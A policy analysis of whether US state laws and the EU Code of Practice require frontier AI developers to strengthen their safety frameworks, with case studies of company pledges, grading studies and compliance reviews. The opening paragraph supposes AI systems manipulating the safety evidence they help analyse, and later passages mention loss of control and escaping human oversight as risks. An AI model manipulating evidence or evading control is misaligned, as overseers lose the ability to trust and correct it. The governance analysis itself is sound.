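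Even if Anthropic completed all five safeguards, it would not have shown that it meets the standard it recommends for every developer at this threshold. That standard requires a strong argument that even state-backed teams could not use or steal a model to cause a catastrophe, which would probably require security at about the fourth of RAND's five levels. Controls would have to apply to everyone with access, including the chief executive. Because AI systems may be doing much of the safety analysis at this stage, Anthropic also recommends that the analysis allow for the possibility that they have manipulated much of the key evidence.

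## Does any law require safety frameworks to get stronger?

No US state law requires safety frameworks to get stronger. California, New York and Illinois require, or will soon require, large developers to publish a safety framework, follow it and review it every year. But a developer may weaken its framework as long as it publishes the change and its reasons. The European Union's Code of Practice comes closer. It calls for frameworks that are "at least state-of-the-art" and that define at least one level of risk the developer's model has not reached. The Code is voluntary, but developers can use it to show that they comply with a binding law, which the European Commission has been able to enforce since August 2026.

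### What the three state laws require

California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. Its main duties are in *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*, which requires a large developer to "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a framework for catastrophic risks. The framework must describe how the developer approaches ten subjects, including capability thresholds, safeguards and the use of outside assessors.

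The developer must review the framework at least once a year and update it "as appropriate". As with other review duties, a developer can comply without changing the framework. Under the law, thresholds "may include" several tiers, so a developer with only one threshold doesn't have to define the next one.

If the developer makes a "material modification" to its framework, it must publish the new text and a justification within 30 days. This rule applies whether the change strengthens or weakens the framework, and it sets no standard for the justification. The law also does not define "material modification", as the law firm DLA Piper (2025) pointed out, so a company might delete a promise it considers minor without explaining why. The main limit is a ban on materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, how the company manages it, or whether the company follows its framework.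 Statements made reasonably and in good faith are exempt.

The framework must also cover how the developer revisits and updates it, "including any criteria that trigger updates". Each developer therefore writes its own rule. A developer that promised an update within 60 days of a model crossing a threshold would take on more legal risk than one that named no trigger, because California's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15* allows a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation when a large developer fails to comply with its own framework. Only the state's Attorney General can sue for the penalty.

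New York's RAISE Act will apply from 1 January 2027. The governor signed it in December 2025 and an amendment in March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The amended text, in New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), has the same annual review and 30-day rule as California's law. It requires somewhat more detail, since a developer must describe "in detail" how it "handles" the ten subjects.

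New York's law also lets a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services write rules. The office may consider further reporting or publication requirements, such as having developers send it their frameworks. This could make a weakened framework easier to notice, but the law doesn't expressly let the office demand stronger safeguards. From 2028 the office must report every year and recommend any changes to the law, so it could propose a duty to strengthen frameworks.

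Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315), adopted in July 2026, repeats the review and justification duties and adds an annual independent audit. The auditor must say whether the developer has substantially complied, describe material deviations, and recommend better ways of ensuring compliance where needed. Because the developer has to follow its own framework, an auditor could report a failure to strengthen it as promised. The auditor doesn't have to assess whether the framework is strong enough. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* notes that neither California nor New York has a comparable audit requirement.

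| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Framework duty starts | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2028, though other parts of the law start in 2027 |
| Review | At least once a year | At least once a year | At least once a year |
| Material change | Publish with a justification within 30 days | Same | Same |
| Independent audit | Not required | Not required | Every year from 2028 |
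| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | Same as New York |

New York's penalties were originally ten times higher, at $10 million and $30 million. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* reports that the amendment cut them and adopted California's definition of a large developer, one with more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. A $1 million penalty is about 0.2 percent of annual revenue for a company just above that threshold.

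The New York and Illinois laws also apply only to models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. As training methods improve, developers need less computing power to reach a given level of ability, so a fixed threshold could miss some dangerous models. A developer could train a model more capable than those of 2026 without being required to have a framework for it.

### What the European Code adds

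The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic risks", large-scale risks specific to models at the frontier. The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, published in July 2025, sets out a way to comply. Independent experts, led by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025), wrote its safety and security chapter.

Companies that sign the Code must assess their framework every 12 months after putting a model on the market, or sooner if they have reasonable grounds to think the framework is no longer adequate or that they are not following it. Such grounds include a serious incident, a safeguard that has become less effective, and a model that has gained materially new abilities. The assessment must consider how the company expects to develop and use its models over the next 12 months. If the assessment reveals a problem, the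 company must update the framework "without undue delay" and explain the change in a changelog.

The duties described so far are to review the framework and update it when circumstances change. The Code goes further by requiring the framework to stay "at least state-of-the-art". Its glossary defines the state of the art as the forefront of research, governance and technology "that goes beyond best practice". As better safeguards and tests appear, a framework that stays the same will eventually fall below this standard. The Seoul commitments asked companies only to take account of emerging best practice.

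This standard also makes it harder for all developers to weaken their frameworks together. Google DeepMind's framework allows weaker security than it recommends if, for example, other developers protect similar models no better. Under the Code, that comparison alone would not justify weaker security, because researchers may have developed better protections than any company uses. But what counts as the state of the art is not fixed, so a company and a regulator could disagree about it for years.

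### The tier that no model has reached

The Code's closest equivalent to a next-level duty combines several rules, which appear in Future of Life Institute's online copy of the text, *Safety & Security Chapter*. The Code names four risks that every signatory with a sufficiently advanced model must consider: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control over a model; large-scale cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. For each risk, the company must define measurable tiers based on a model's capabilities, including at least one tier "that has not been reached by the model". The framework must also outline the safeguards that each tier would need.

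Suppose a company has two tiers for cyberattacks, and its new model reaches Tier 2. The framework then has no higher cyber tier, so the company has to define Tier 3 and outline safeguards for it. When a later model reaches Tier 3, the company has to define Tier 4. Like Anthropic's 2023 pledge, the Code requires a new tier each time a model reaches the highest existing one.

| Element | Anthropic's 2023 pledge | The EU Code |
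|---|---|---|
| What must exist | A definition of the next level and its tests; on the broader reading, its safeguards too | A measurable higher tier and a high-level description of its safeguards |
| Deadline | Before training goes past the point where a model sets off the current level's tests | Within four weeks of notifying the Commission about the model, and at least two weeks before it goes on the market |
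| Who judges | Anthropic | The company, but the Commission's AI Office can check |
| Consequence | Pause training | Possible action under the AI Act |

The Code covers safeguards more clearly than Anthropic's detailed 2023 commitments did. In May 2025, before the Code existed, Anthropic had no ASL-4 measures against misuse, which would have been hard to reconcile with the Code. The Code is weaker than those commitments on tests, because it requires each tier to be measurable but does not require a company to publish a test for it in advance.

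A company could also satisfy the rule with a tier so high that it will be of no use for years. For example, if the only unreached tier in its cyber framework were a model that can disable every power grid in the world, the company would have no duty to write anything for the many dangerous abilities below that point. The Code requires tiers to be "appropriate", which gives the AI Office a basis for objecting, but it does not say how far apart they should be.

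The description of safeguards can also be brief. Google DeepMind's current framework lets the company choose specific measures once a model reaches a threshold. The Code permits this if the framework already outlines those measures in general terms.

The rule might apply, for example, to OpenAI's Astra model, whose Critical rating put it in the highest cyber tier of OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework. If OpenAI relies on that document under the Code and offers Astra in the EU, the Code required OpenAI to define a higher tier. OpenAI may have done so in a version sent only to the AI Office.

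#### Forecasting the next tier

Companies must also estimate when they will have a model that exceeds the highest tier any of their models has reached. They can give a range of dates or a probability distribution, and must explain their assumptions. For example, a company might give a 60 percent chance of reaching its next biological tier by the end of 2027.

An estimate doesn't oblige the company to have any safeguards ready by the estimated date. But it does address a weakness of next-level duties, since a company may otherwise notice only afterwards that a model has crossed a threshold. A company that forecast a crossing within six months can hardly claim to be surprised by it. The company must also act before the crossing if it can foresee that a model's risks will soon be unacceptable.

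In a separate report on each model, the company adds to the forecast by describing how it intends to develop the model over the next six months, how future models may differ, and which new safeguards it plans for them. The AI Office receives this report and the full framework, normally without redactions. The public gets only summaries, and only where publishing them is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks. The AI Office could therefore compare forecasts with results year after year, which most outsiders could not do.

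### Which provisions require strengthening?

| Provision | Where | Type of duty |
|---|---|---|
| Review the framework every year | All three states | Review only |
| Publish and justify material changes | All three states | Disclosure; the change can go in either direction |
| Describe what triggers an update | All three states | Description; it can become a duty to update if the company names a trigger |
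| Follow one's own framework | All three states | Depends on what the company has promised |
| Independent audit | Illinois | A check on compliance |
| Assess the framework every 12 months, or sooner if needed | EU Code | Review only |
| Keep the framework's contents and forecasts up to date | EU Code | Update when something changes |
| Keep the framework at least state-of-the-art | EU Code | Strengthen as the field advances |
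| Define an unreached tier and outline its safeguards | EU Code | Strengthen when a model reaches the top tier |
| Proceed only if a model's risks are acceptable | EU Code | Strengthen safeguards if needed, though not always the framework |

#### A weaker framework, published on time

Suppose a developer's framework requires staff to review any account its filters flag for questions about biological weapons within a day of the flag. At its annual review, the developer drops this step. It publishes the new framework two weeks later and explains that its automated filters now work well enough alone.

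The developer has not broken California's law as long as it reasonably believes its explanation and the new text still covers the ten subjects. It would have broken the law if it had stopped the staff reviews while the old framework still applied.

The answer will be the same under New York law from January 2027. The developer could still remove this safeguard, but it would have to describe its remaining safeguards in more detail.

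The change would also be lawful in Illinois from 2028. An auditor could report that the developer had stopped the reviews too early or had missed the 30-day deadline, but the law does not require the auditor to judge whether dropping the reviews was wise.

In the European Union, the developer may have broken the Code. It must be able to show that the remaining risk is acceptable, with a safety margin in case someone defeats the filters, and that its framework as a whole is still at least state-of-the-art. It can probably show both if its filters really have improved that much, but probably not if research shows that filters alone miss many dangerous users.

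Even then, a developer that breaks the Code doesn't automatically break the AI Act. In *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, the European Commission calls the Code a voluntary tool for demonstrating compliance, and a company may use other means. To establish a breach of the Act, the Commission would have to show that the developer had failed to assess or reduce systemic risks as the Act requires. Conversely, Samwald and colleagues state that following the Code is not "conclusive evidence" of compliance.

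### How a voluntary promise becomes enforceable

The state laws don't require next-level duties, but they can make one binding if a company adopts it voluntarily. Suppose a company writes in its California framework that it will publish safeguards for Level 3 before any of its models reaches Level 2. The law requires the company to comply with its framework, so the Attorney General can seek a penalty if a model reaches Level 2 before the company has published those safeguards.

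The company can avoid keeping the promise by deleting it before the model reaches Level 2, much as Anthropic withdrew its own pledge in March 2025. SB 53 would then require the company only to publish a justification. It would have 30 days to do so, and outsiders could spend several weeks relying on a promise that the company had already withdrawn.

A promise is therefore enforceable only while the company keeps it in its framework. This is still an improvement on a purely voluntary policy, because a company that expects to miss a deadline has to withdraw the promise beforehand instead of letting the deadline pass.

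The same rule gives companies a reason to keep precise promises out of the legal document, because the Attorney General can more easily prove a breach when a framework has dates and named deliverables. The fine is small for a company of this size, but a lawsuit could also embarrass it and worry its investors. A cautious lawyer would advise putting the minimum in the legal framework and the ambitious goals elsewhere.

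The two leading American developers, OpenAI and Anthropic, can each make safety commitments outside the document they use to comply with California's SB 53. OpenAI's halt rule is in its Preparedness Framework, not in the document it designated for California. If OpenAI did break that rule in August 2026, California would probably find it hard to penalize the company. Anthropic's compliance framework is separate from its Responsible Scaling Policy, so missing one of its roadmap dates would not in itself breach SB 53 unless the compliance framework also contained that goal.

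A voluntary document could still fall within the law. New York and Illinois define a framework as "documented technical and organizational protocols to manage, assess, and mitigate catastrophic risks". This definition depends on what a document contains, and both companies' voluntary policies seem to fit it. The companies would reply that the law covers only the one framework each publishes to comply. That seems the more natural reading, since the law refers to a developer's "own frontier AI framework" in the singular, but a court could disagree.

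The ban on misleading statements is a firmer basis. It covers any materially false statement, in any document, about how a developer manages catastrophic risk. An honest promise that the company later fails to keep is probably not a false statement. But a company could face a penalty for announcing that it had achieved a safety goal when it knew it had not, even if the goal was voluntary. Anthropic's statements about whether it has met its roadmap goals could therefore have legal consequences, although the goals themselves are not binding.

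Keeping two documents isn't necessarily bad. Anthropic might never have published a goal as uncertain as automated red-teaming if missing it could have led to a lawsuit. But the state laws allow the legal document to contain no forward-looking duty. The EU Code avoids this problem by requiring every framework to include a tier that hasn't been reached, whatever a company promises elsewhere.

### Who has signed, and what can the EU enforce?

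The Commission lists 21 companies that have signed the whole Code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. Meta declined to sign (Bertuzzi, 2025, *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released*). The AI Act still applies to Meta, which must show by other means that it manages systemic risks.

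Of the twelve companies that METR found with published frameworks, seven have signed at least the safety chapter. G42, Magic, Meta, Naver and Nvidia have not. Mistral AI has signed, although METR found no framework from it under the Seoul commitments. Signing doesn't always bring safety duties, because the chapter applies only to the most advanced models. Its drafters assumed that between 5 and 15 companies would have such models.

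The duties in the AI Act have applied to new models since 2 August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later. Companies have until 2 August 2027 to bring older models into line, according to Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice*. The AI Office, which enforces the duties for the Commission, can demand documents, evaluate models and order a company to correct problems. The Commission can also restrict access to the market and impose fines of up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million (Stan 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). A company with a turnover of €10 billion could be fined up to €300 million, far more than any of the three states can seek for a single violation.

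Outsiders can also start a case. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), a report in the Chinese business outlet Yicai, describes a complaints tool open to anyone, a channel for companies that build on a general-purpose model, and a confidential channel for whistleblowers. Someone who suspects that a framework lacks a tier the model has not yet reached could use the public tool, but would often have only a summary of the framework to rely on, so an employee would be better placed to prove it.

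#### Enforcement so far

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, three weeks after its powers took effect, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Such a request is an early step and does not mean that a company has broken the law.

In October, Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) identified incidents at AI laboratories as the first test of the EU's new enforcement powers. Pressure had been building since the Hugging Face break-in in July. 高 reported that Brando Benifei, who had steered the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the break-in from a company blog post.

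Such incidents could lead to a case about strengthening a framework, because a serious incident is one ground for an early assessment under the Code. The AI Office could ask OpenAI whether it carried out that assessment after the break-in and what it changed as a result. There is no known EU fine or finding of breach over the unreached-tier rule or the state-of-the-art standard.

California's enforcement record is harder to establish, because complaints and investigations may stay private unless the Attorney General sues. New York cannot enforce its framework duties until January 2027, and Illinois cannot enforce its own until January 2028.

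## How could an outsider judge whether such a duty has been kept?

An outsider can judge fairly well whether a developer has kept a forward-looking duty if the duty has a due date, a public deliverable and a surviving copy of its original wording. Most such duties lack at least one of these, so the outsider has to rely on the developer or on a reviewer to whom the developer has given access. Published gradings of safety frameworks help only a little, because they mostly score the current text. A company can lose marks for a missing safeguard, but it rarely loses more marks for having promised to add that safeguard.

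### What the grading studies measure

An early proposal, *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* (Alaga, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024), suggested grading frameworks from A to F on each of seven criteria, made concrete by 21 indicators. It included sample grades to show how the rubric would work.

In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, SaferAI applied a much longer list, of 65 weighted criteria, to twelve frameworks. Scores on each criterion ranged from 0 percent for a subject the framework never mentions to 100 percent for exemplary treatment. One researcher made the first pass on each criterion, and others checked the scores for consistency. Anthropic scored highest at 34 percent, followed by OpenAI at 33 percent. Cohere scored lowest at 8 percent, and the median was 18 percent. Combining the best passage from any company on each criterion would have produced a framework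 scoring 54 percent. The study covers version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, not the 2026 rewrite.

The criterion most directly about future work is whether a company has credible plans for showing that a dangerous model will not escape human control. It makes up 1.5 percent of the total score (0.25 × 0.5 × 0.3 × 0.4). No company scored above 25 percent on it.

A few other criteria concern levels that a company has not yet written. SaferAI gave marks for describing security measures at every threshold, so OpenAI lost some for describing them for High but not Critical, and Anthropic lost some for setting no security standard for ASL-4. But a company that had never promised to fill such a gap would have lost the same marks. SaferAI also gave Anthropic 100 percent for stating how often it tests its models. That mark was for the wording, and Anthropic had already missed its testing deadline once.

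SaferAI acknowledges that it took each framework at face value, so it could not tell whether a company followed its framework or had set its thresholds too high to be useful. SaferAI had also helped write G42's framework, which came third.

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) covers companies' conduct as well as their written frameworks. Seven experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators, using public evidence up to 3 June 2026 and survey answers from five of the companies. Each expert decided how much weight to give each indicator, and the institute averaged their grades. The average grades for safety frameworks ranged from B- for Anthropic to F for DeepSeek and Mistral.

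One of the 37 indicators concerns the Seoul commitments, but none is devoted to the deadlines companies set themselves. The experts could still take broken promises into account, and one wrote that Anthropic's retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". Anthropic nevertheless got the highest grade for its framework. These judgements are compatible because the experts graded each company against an absolute standard, not its earlier promises. But someone who saw only the grade would not learn of the retreat. The institute also keeps individual grades confidential, so outsiders can't see how far the experts disagreed.

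The choice of evidence can reverse a ranking. SaferAI scored Meta one point higher than Google DeepMind because Meta's text contained more explicit commitments, but the institute's experts gave Google DeepMind the better grade.

#### A study of promises and conduct

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) came closer to testing whether companies do what they promise. It split eight voluntary commitments that companies had made to the White House since 2023 into 30 yes-or-no questions, and scored 16 companies using evidence they had published by the end of 2024. The average score was 53 percent, with OpenAI highest at 83 percent and Apple lowest at 13 percent.

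A low score does not prove that a company broke its commitments. Wang and colleagues gave credit only where there was public evidence, and the companies had promised to publish very little of it. Eleven of the 16 companies scored zero on protecting their model weights, but some of them may have good security that they prefer not to describe.

A high score can also mislead. The companies did best on marking AI-made audio and images, averaging 92 percent, partly because many of them had no models that generate either and so passed automatically. Next-level duties carry the same risk, because a company whose models never reach a threshold has a perfect record even if it has delivered nothing.

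Two of the researchers scored every question separately before discussing their answers. They agreed on 363 of 480, or about 76 percent. Since roughly half the final answers were yes, two people guessing at random would have agreed about half the time. Wang and colleagues attributed the disagreements mainly to vague commitments and to uneven detail in what companies published. They recommended that future commitments state a specific goal and what evidence would show that a company had met it, and that companies report on their progress, for example after six months.

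Their questions were mostly about what a company was already doing. A promise to do more in the future is harder to score, because the judge also needs to know what the company was doing at the start.

### Checks that companies run or commission

Anthropic published a review of its own compliance in October 2024, when version 2.0 of its policy took effect. It reported four shortfalls from the policy's first year. The latest round of tests finished three days after the three-month deadline, and Anthropic said the delay allowed better testing. In one subject, the tests were not designed to establish the sixfold safety margin the policy called for. The other two concerned placeholder tasks that had been replaced and test techniques that were missing. Anthropic judged that all four posed minimal risk.

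Anthropic then lengthened the testing interval from three months to six so staff would not have to rush. In three of the four cases, its remedy included changing or clarifying the policy. For the missing techniques, it started tracking the gaps.

Each change may have been sensible. Three days is a trivial delay, and a rushed test can miss a dangerous ability. The review also told outsiders things they could not have found out themselves. But Anthropic itself had set the deadline, reported the breach, assessed the harm and doubled the time allowed. An independent reviewer might have reached the same conclusions, which would then have been easier to believe.

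Anthropic has also promised to commission an outside review about once a year. The review covers whether the company followed its procedures, not whether the results were good. Anthropic's public log of policy changes and reports listed no such review in mid-November 2026. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams and colleagues, 2025) cited the promise in May 2025, so at least one review has probably fallen due, though it may have taken place in private.

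In its published reviews of Anthropic's Risk Reports, METR examines the company's arguments about risk. A reviewer could find those arguments sound without noticing that the company had missed a procedural deadline. Since July 2026, Anthropic has also allowed several reviewers to split a report, as long as at least one of them sees each part.

### What a third-party compliance review could add

Homewood and colleagues distinguish a compliance review, which checks whether a company followed its framework, from an adequacy review, which assesses whether the framework is good enough. For a next-level duty, a compliance review could confirm that the company wrote the next standard on time, but an adequacy review would be needed to judge whether that standard would be effective.

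No single kind of reviewer has all the necessary skills. The big accounting firms have long experience of compliance work but know little about frontier AI. Organisations that test AI models, such as METR and Apollo Research, know frontier AI but have little experience of compliance work. Homewood and colleagues therefore suggest that an accounting firm work with a testing organisation.

The reviewer could see anything from organisation charts to system logs and the models themselves. For a forward-looking duty, the most useful evidence may be routine records, such as board minutes or an approval email, that can show when a company adopted a standard. Outsiders can't establish that timing for OpenAI's Astra safeguards.

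Before the review, the company could turn each promise into a set of controls that a reviewer can mark yes or no. In an example from Homewood and colleagues, the controls for keeping a safety case accurate after a model's release include two named people to monitor it and a quarterly review of the threats. For a promise to define the next safety level, the controls might be a named author, a date for the first draft and a forecast of when a model will cross the current threshold. A reviewer could then report that the work was behind schedule before the company missed its deadline.

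In the least demanding version of an outside review, an accounting firm reads high-level documents and the company announces that a review took place, but it doesn't delay any development or releases, whatever the result. In the most demanding version, experts get technical access, the company publishes a summary, and it holds back some development or releases until it complies in key areas. Homewood and colleagues think leading developers could already manage the least demanding version or an intermediate one with an annual review.

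Such reviews have familiar weaknesses. Reviewers want their clients to hire them again, and employees may hold back information for fear of retaliation. If the framework is vague enough, almost any conduct complies with it and the review becomes a formality.

An annual review would also be too slow for some next-level duties. Anthropic withdrew its pledge and activated ASL-3 within about seven weeks, a period that could easily fall between two reviews. A review before each major release would catch more, but companies are likely to resist one that could delay a launch.

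### When a company deletes the promise first

A company that deletes a promise before it falls due can't breach it on the due date. Anthropic's withdrawal of its 2023 pledge is the clearest example, and xAI may offer another. According to *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, xAI's draft framework contained specific capability thresholds, and its Grok 4 model exceeded the cyber thresholds in July 2025. The version that xAI published in August no longer included them. The draft exempted models already in development, so it may never have covered Grok 4, but outsiders could only raise that question if they had a copy of the draft.

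#### Archives and redlines

The simplest remedy is a dated archive of every version, with redlines showing what changed. Anthropic lists nine versions of its policy with their effective dates. It lists redlines for versions 2.2, 3.1, 3.2, 3.3 and 3.4, but not for 2.0, 2.1 or 3.0, the three that most reduced its duty to define future levels.

A redline would have been little help with versions 2.0 and 3.0, because Anthropic rewrote so much of the text. For rewrites that large, a short list of withdrawn promises would be more useful. Version 2.1 was a smaller revision, and a redline posted beside it would have made the deletion easy to find.

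Outsiders should also keep their own copies of companies' documents. Wang and colleagues found that companies often remove documents from their websites or bury them several layers deep.

#### Judging by the original text

With an archive of past policies, an outsider can judge a company both by its original promise and by the policy in force when that promise would have fallen due. For Anthropic in May 2025, the outsider would find that it had partly kept its original pledge and then withdrawn it, but had complied with the policy in force at that time.

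An outsider can judge a company by the original text of its promises and still allow it to correct mistakes. Anthropic's 2023 threshold for autonomy, for example, turned out to be too low, and it would have been foolish to keep applying it for the sake of consistency. In such a case, the outsider can record that the company withdrew a promise for a good reason, which is different from both keeping it and breaking it.

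Outsiders need to know why a developer changed its framework to judge whether the reason was good. SaferAI points out that without a change log, they can't easily tell whether a change reflects learning or weakens the framework. It cites Anthropic's explanation of version 3.0 of its framework as evidence that companies can be more open about such changes, even though that version removed the promise to pause unilaterally.

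#### Notice before deletion

A notice period would go further, because the company would have to announce a deletion in advance and keep the old promise until the period ended. The American state laws require notice only after a change. If Anthropic had given 90 days' notice on 31 March 2025, its pledge would have lasted until 29 June and still applied when the company released Claude Opus 4. With 30 days' notice, the pledge would have expired before the release.

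A long notice period also keeps bad rules in force for longer, and a company that can't easily delete its promises may promise less. An exception could address the first problem by letting the company immediately tighten a rule, or replace one that an independent reviewer agreed was mistaken. The second problem has no simple solution. A notice period probably suits a few important promises better than a whole framework.

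### When the developer declares its own trigger

Anthropic and OpenAI each decide whether their own models have crossed a threshold, and a company whose safeguards are unfinished has a reason to delay that decision. Both companies declared inconvenient thresholds met in 2026, so they don't always delay, but outsiders have no way to know how often they have.

One remedy is to let an outside body declare when the trigger has been met. METR's study of the pace of research at Anthropic shows that outsiders with private data can form their own view. But that may not settle the matter, because METR's plausible range for the speed-up ran from below to above the doubling in Anthropic's threshold. An outside judge would need a rule for such cases, for example that the threshold counts as crossed unless the evidence rules it out.

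The judge would also need early access. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that external testing had finished only after a period of broad use inside the company. A tester who arrives at that stage can't trigger a duty that was due during training. The judge would also need to be free to publish. None of the twelve frameworks in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* promised that the company would not interfere with an outside evaluator's findings.

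Developers can reasonably object that a mistaken declaration might halt very expensive work, and that the outside body would not bear the cost. As a compromise, the company could keep the decision and outsiders could check how it was made. Homewood and colleagues give the process for deciding whether a model has crossed a threshold as an example of a key area. A company could agree to delay certain work if reviewers found that it had not followed that process.

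A company could also set a date, promising to publish its next safeguards before a model reaches the current threshold or by 1 July, whichever comes first. It could not then extend the deadline past 1 July by delaying its declaration that a model had reached the threshold, though the date itself might be badly chosen.

### When the deliverable is secret

Anthropic's report on data retention, one of its completed roadmap goals, is an internal document. The company had good reason not to publish a list of weaknesses in its monitoring. But outsiders have only its word that the report exists and is as comprehensive as it promised.

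In other industries, the usual solution is to give reviewers confidential access. They can read documents in a secure room, with limited permissions and a log of every file they open. Homewood and colleagues describe an intermediate version in which the public learns the overall result, while government bodies, industry groups and business customers receive a private summary.

This kind of access creates its own risks. Homewood and colleagues cite a study that found third parties caused 247 security incidents at public companies between 2000 and 2020. They also describe a case in which someone at Amazon Web Services noticed a weakness during a compliance review and later used it to reach customer data at the bank Capital One. The precautions reduce these risks but add cost, and the public still has to trust a reviewer whom the company pays.

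Employees can provide a partial check, since they may notice when a public claim doesn't match an internal document. In July 2026 Anthropic narrowed this check by changing who must receive its unredacted Risk Reports, from all staff with regular clearance to at least 200 employees. The same revision helped outsiders slightly by requiring the public version to show where Anthropic had removed material.

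An easier step would be for the company to publish a digital fingerprint of the secret document on the due date. This is a short code calculated from the file, and any change to the file would produce a different code. A reviewer who saw the document a year later could confirm that the company had finished it on time and had not altered it since. Outsiders could not learn the contents from the code, so they could not use it to judge whether the document was any good.

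### When nobody has defined "stronger"

Google DeepMind's September 2025 revision shows why it can be hard to say whether a framework has become stronger. Google DeepMind added manipulation to the risks the framework covers. But *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* records that the company also merged two cyber thresholds into one and replaced the names of three internal councils with a reference to an "appropriate governance function". Readers could therefore call the framework stronger if they care most about coverage, or weaker if they care about accountability.

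An outsider could score every version of a framework against the same criteria, which would at least make the comparison consistent. SaferAI keeps its method fixed for this purpose, and it lowered Google DeepMind's and xAI's scores on several criteria after they revised their frameworks in 2025.

The overall result still depends on the weights. SaferAI's four areas count equally, which puts Anthropic one point ahead of OpenAI.

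| Area | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Identifying risks | 26 | 32 |
| Analysing risks | 21 | 28 |
| Treating risks | 41 | 38 |
| Governance | 49 | 35 |
| Total with equal weights | 34 | 33 |
| Total if governance counts for 10 percent and the others for 30 percent each | 31 | 33 |

Neither set of weights is obviously wrong. Similarly, a revision that improved governance but weakened risk analysis could count as progress or decline, depending on how the two are weighted.

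Companies can also score well on their documents through good drafting. Companies outside the five leading developers had the highest score on 16 of the 65 criteria. SaferAI suggests that these companies may find it easier to publish ambitious promises because they face less pressure to carry them out.

A measure of results, such as the share of skilled attackers who get past a model's filters, would avoid this. Companies rarely commit to such figures, and none scored above 10 percent on SaferAI's criterion for measurable safeguards against misuse. The figures would also need careful reading, because if attackers improve, a company may have to strengthen its filters considerably just to keep the attackers' success rate from rising.

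A scale of maturity may work better for a continuing duty. Homewood and colleagues give an example for a promise to forecast when models will reach capability thresholds. At the first of five levels, the company makes few forecasts or none. At the third, it makes them consistently and uses them in decisions, and at the fourth it measures how accurate they were. A reviewer could report that a company had moved from level two to level three in a year. However, such a scale takes a lot of work to create, and a company could move up it even as its models' capabilities grew faster than its safeguards improved.

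### Three duties judged by the same elements

The table applies the five elements of a checkable duty to three promises: Anthropic's 2023 pledge to define ASL-4, the Seoul promise to keep investing in better risk management, and Anthropic's roadmap goal on finding jailbreaks.

| | 2023 pledge | Seoul duty to keep improving | Jailbreak goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Reaching ASL-3, or an earlier point in training | None, because the duty is continuous | 1 January 2027 |
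| Deliverable | A definition of ASL-4 and its tests; on the broader reading, its safeguards too | Investment in assessing risks, setting thresholds and making safeguards effective | A working internal method |
| Standard | None beyond "define" | "Advancing", with no measure | At least as good as the combined efforts of bug bounty participants |
| Judge | Anthropic | Nobody named | Anthropic |
| Consequence | A pause in training | None | Anthropic must report a miss, but has not broken its policy |
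| Fairest verdict | Partly kept, then withdrawn | Probably kept by any developer that is still improving its tests | Achieved early, on Anthropic's own evidence |
| Main disagreement | Which text counts, and what "define" means | How much improvement is enough | Whether the published comparison covers the whole goal |

Two fair judges could agree on every fact about the 2023 pledge and still reach different verdicts if one judged it by the announcement and the other by the detailed commitments in the policy. More evidence would not resolve their disagreement. Anthropic's training records could settle only the narrower question of whether the thresholds came before the deadline.

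Judges would disagree about what counts as keeping the Seoul duty. Wang and colleagues gave credit for any constructive step, even if the company also did something that undermined it. For example, they credited Meta with protecting children because it works with child-safety organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of some abuse. By that method, a developer that added one useful biology test would pass. A stricter judge would ask whether the developer's risk management had kept pace with its models, and might fail it. The wording supports the more lenient reading, since the companies promised to advance their ability to manage risk but not at any particular speed.

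The dispute over the jailbreak goal is much narrower. The published comparison left out chemical weapons and used only the best single human entry, and the judges would differ only over how much those gaps matter. An outside tester could probably settle this by adding chemical questions and pooling the human submissions, if Anthropic let them run the system.
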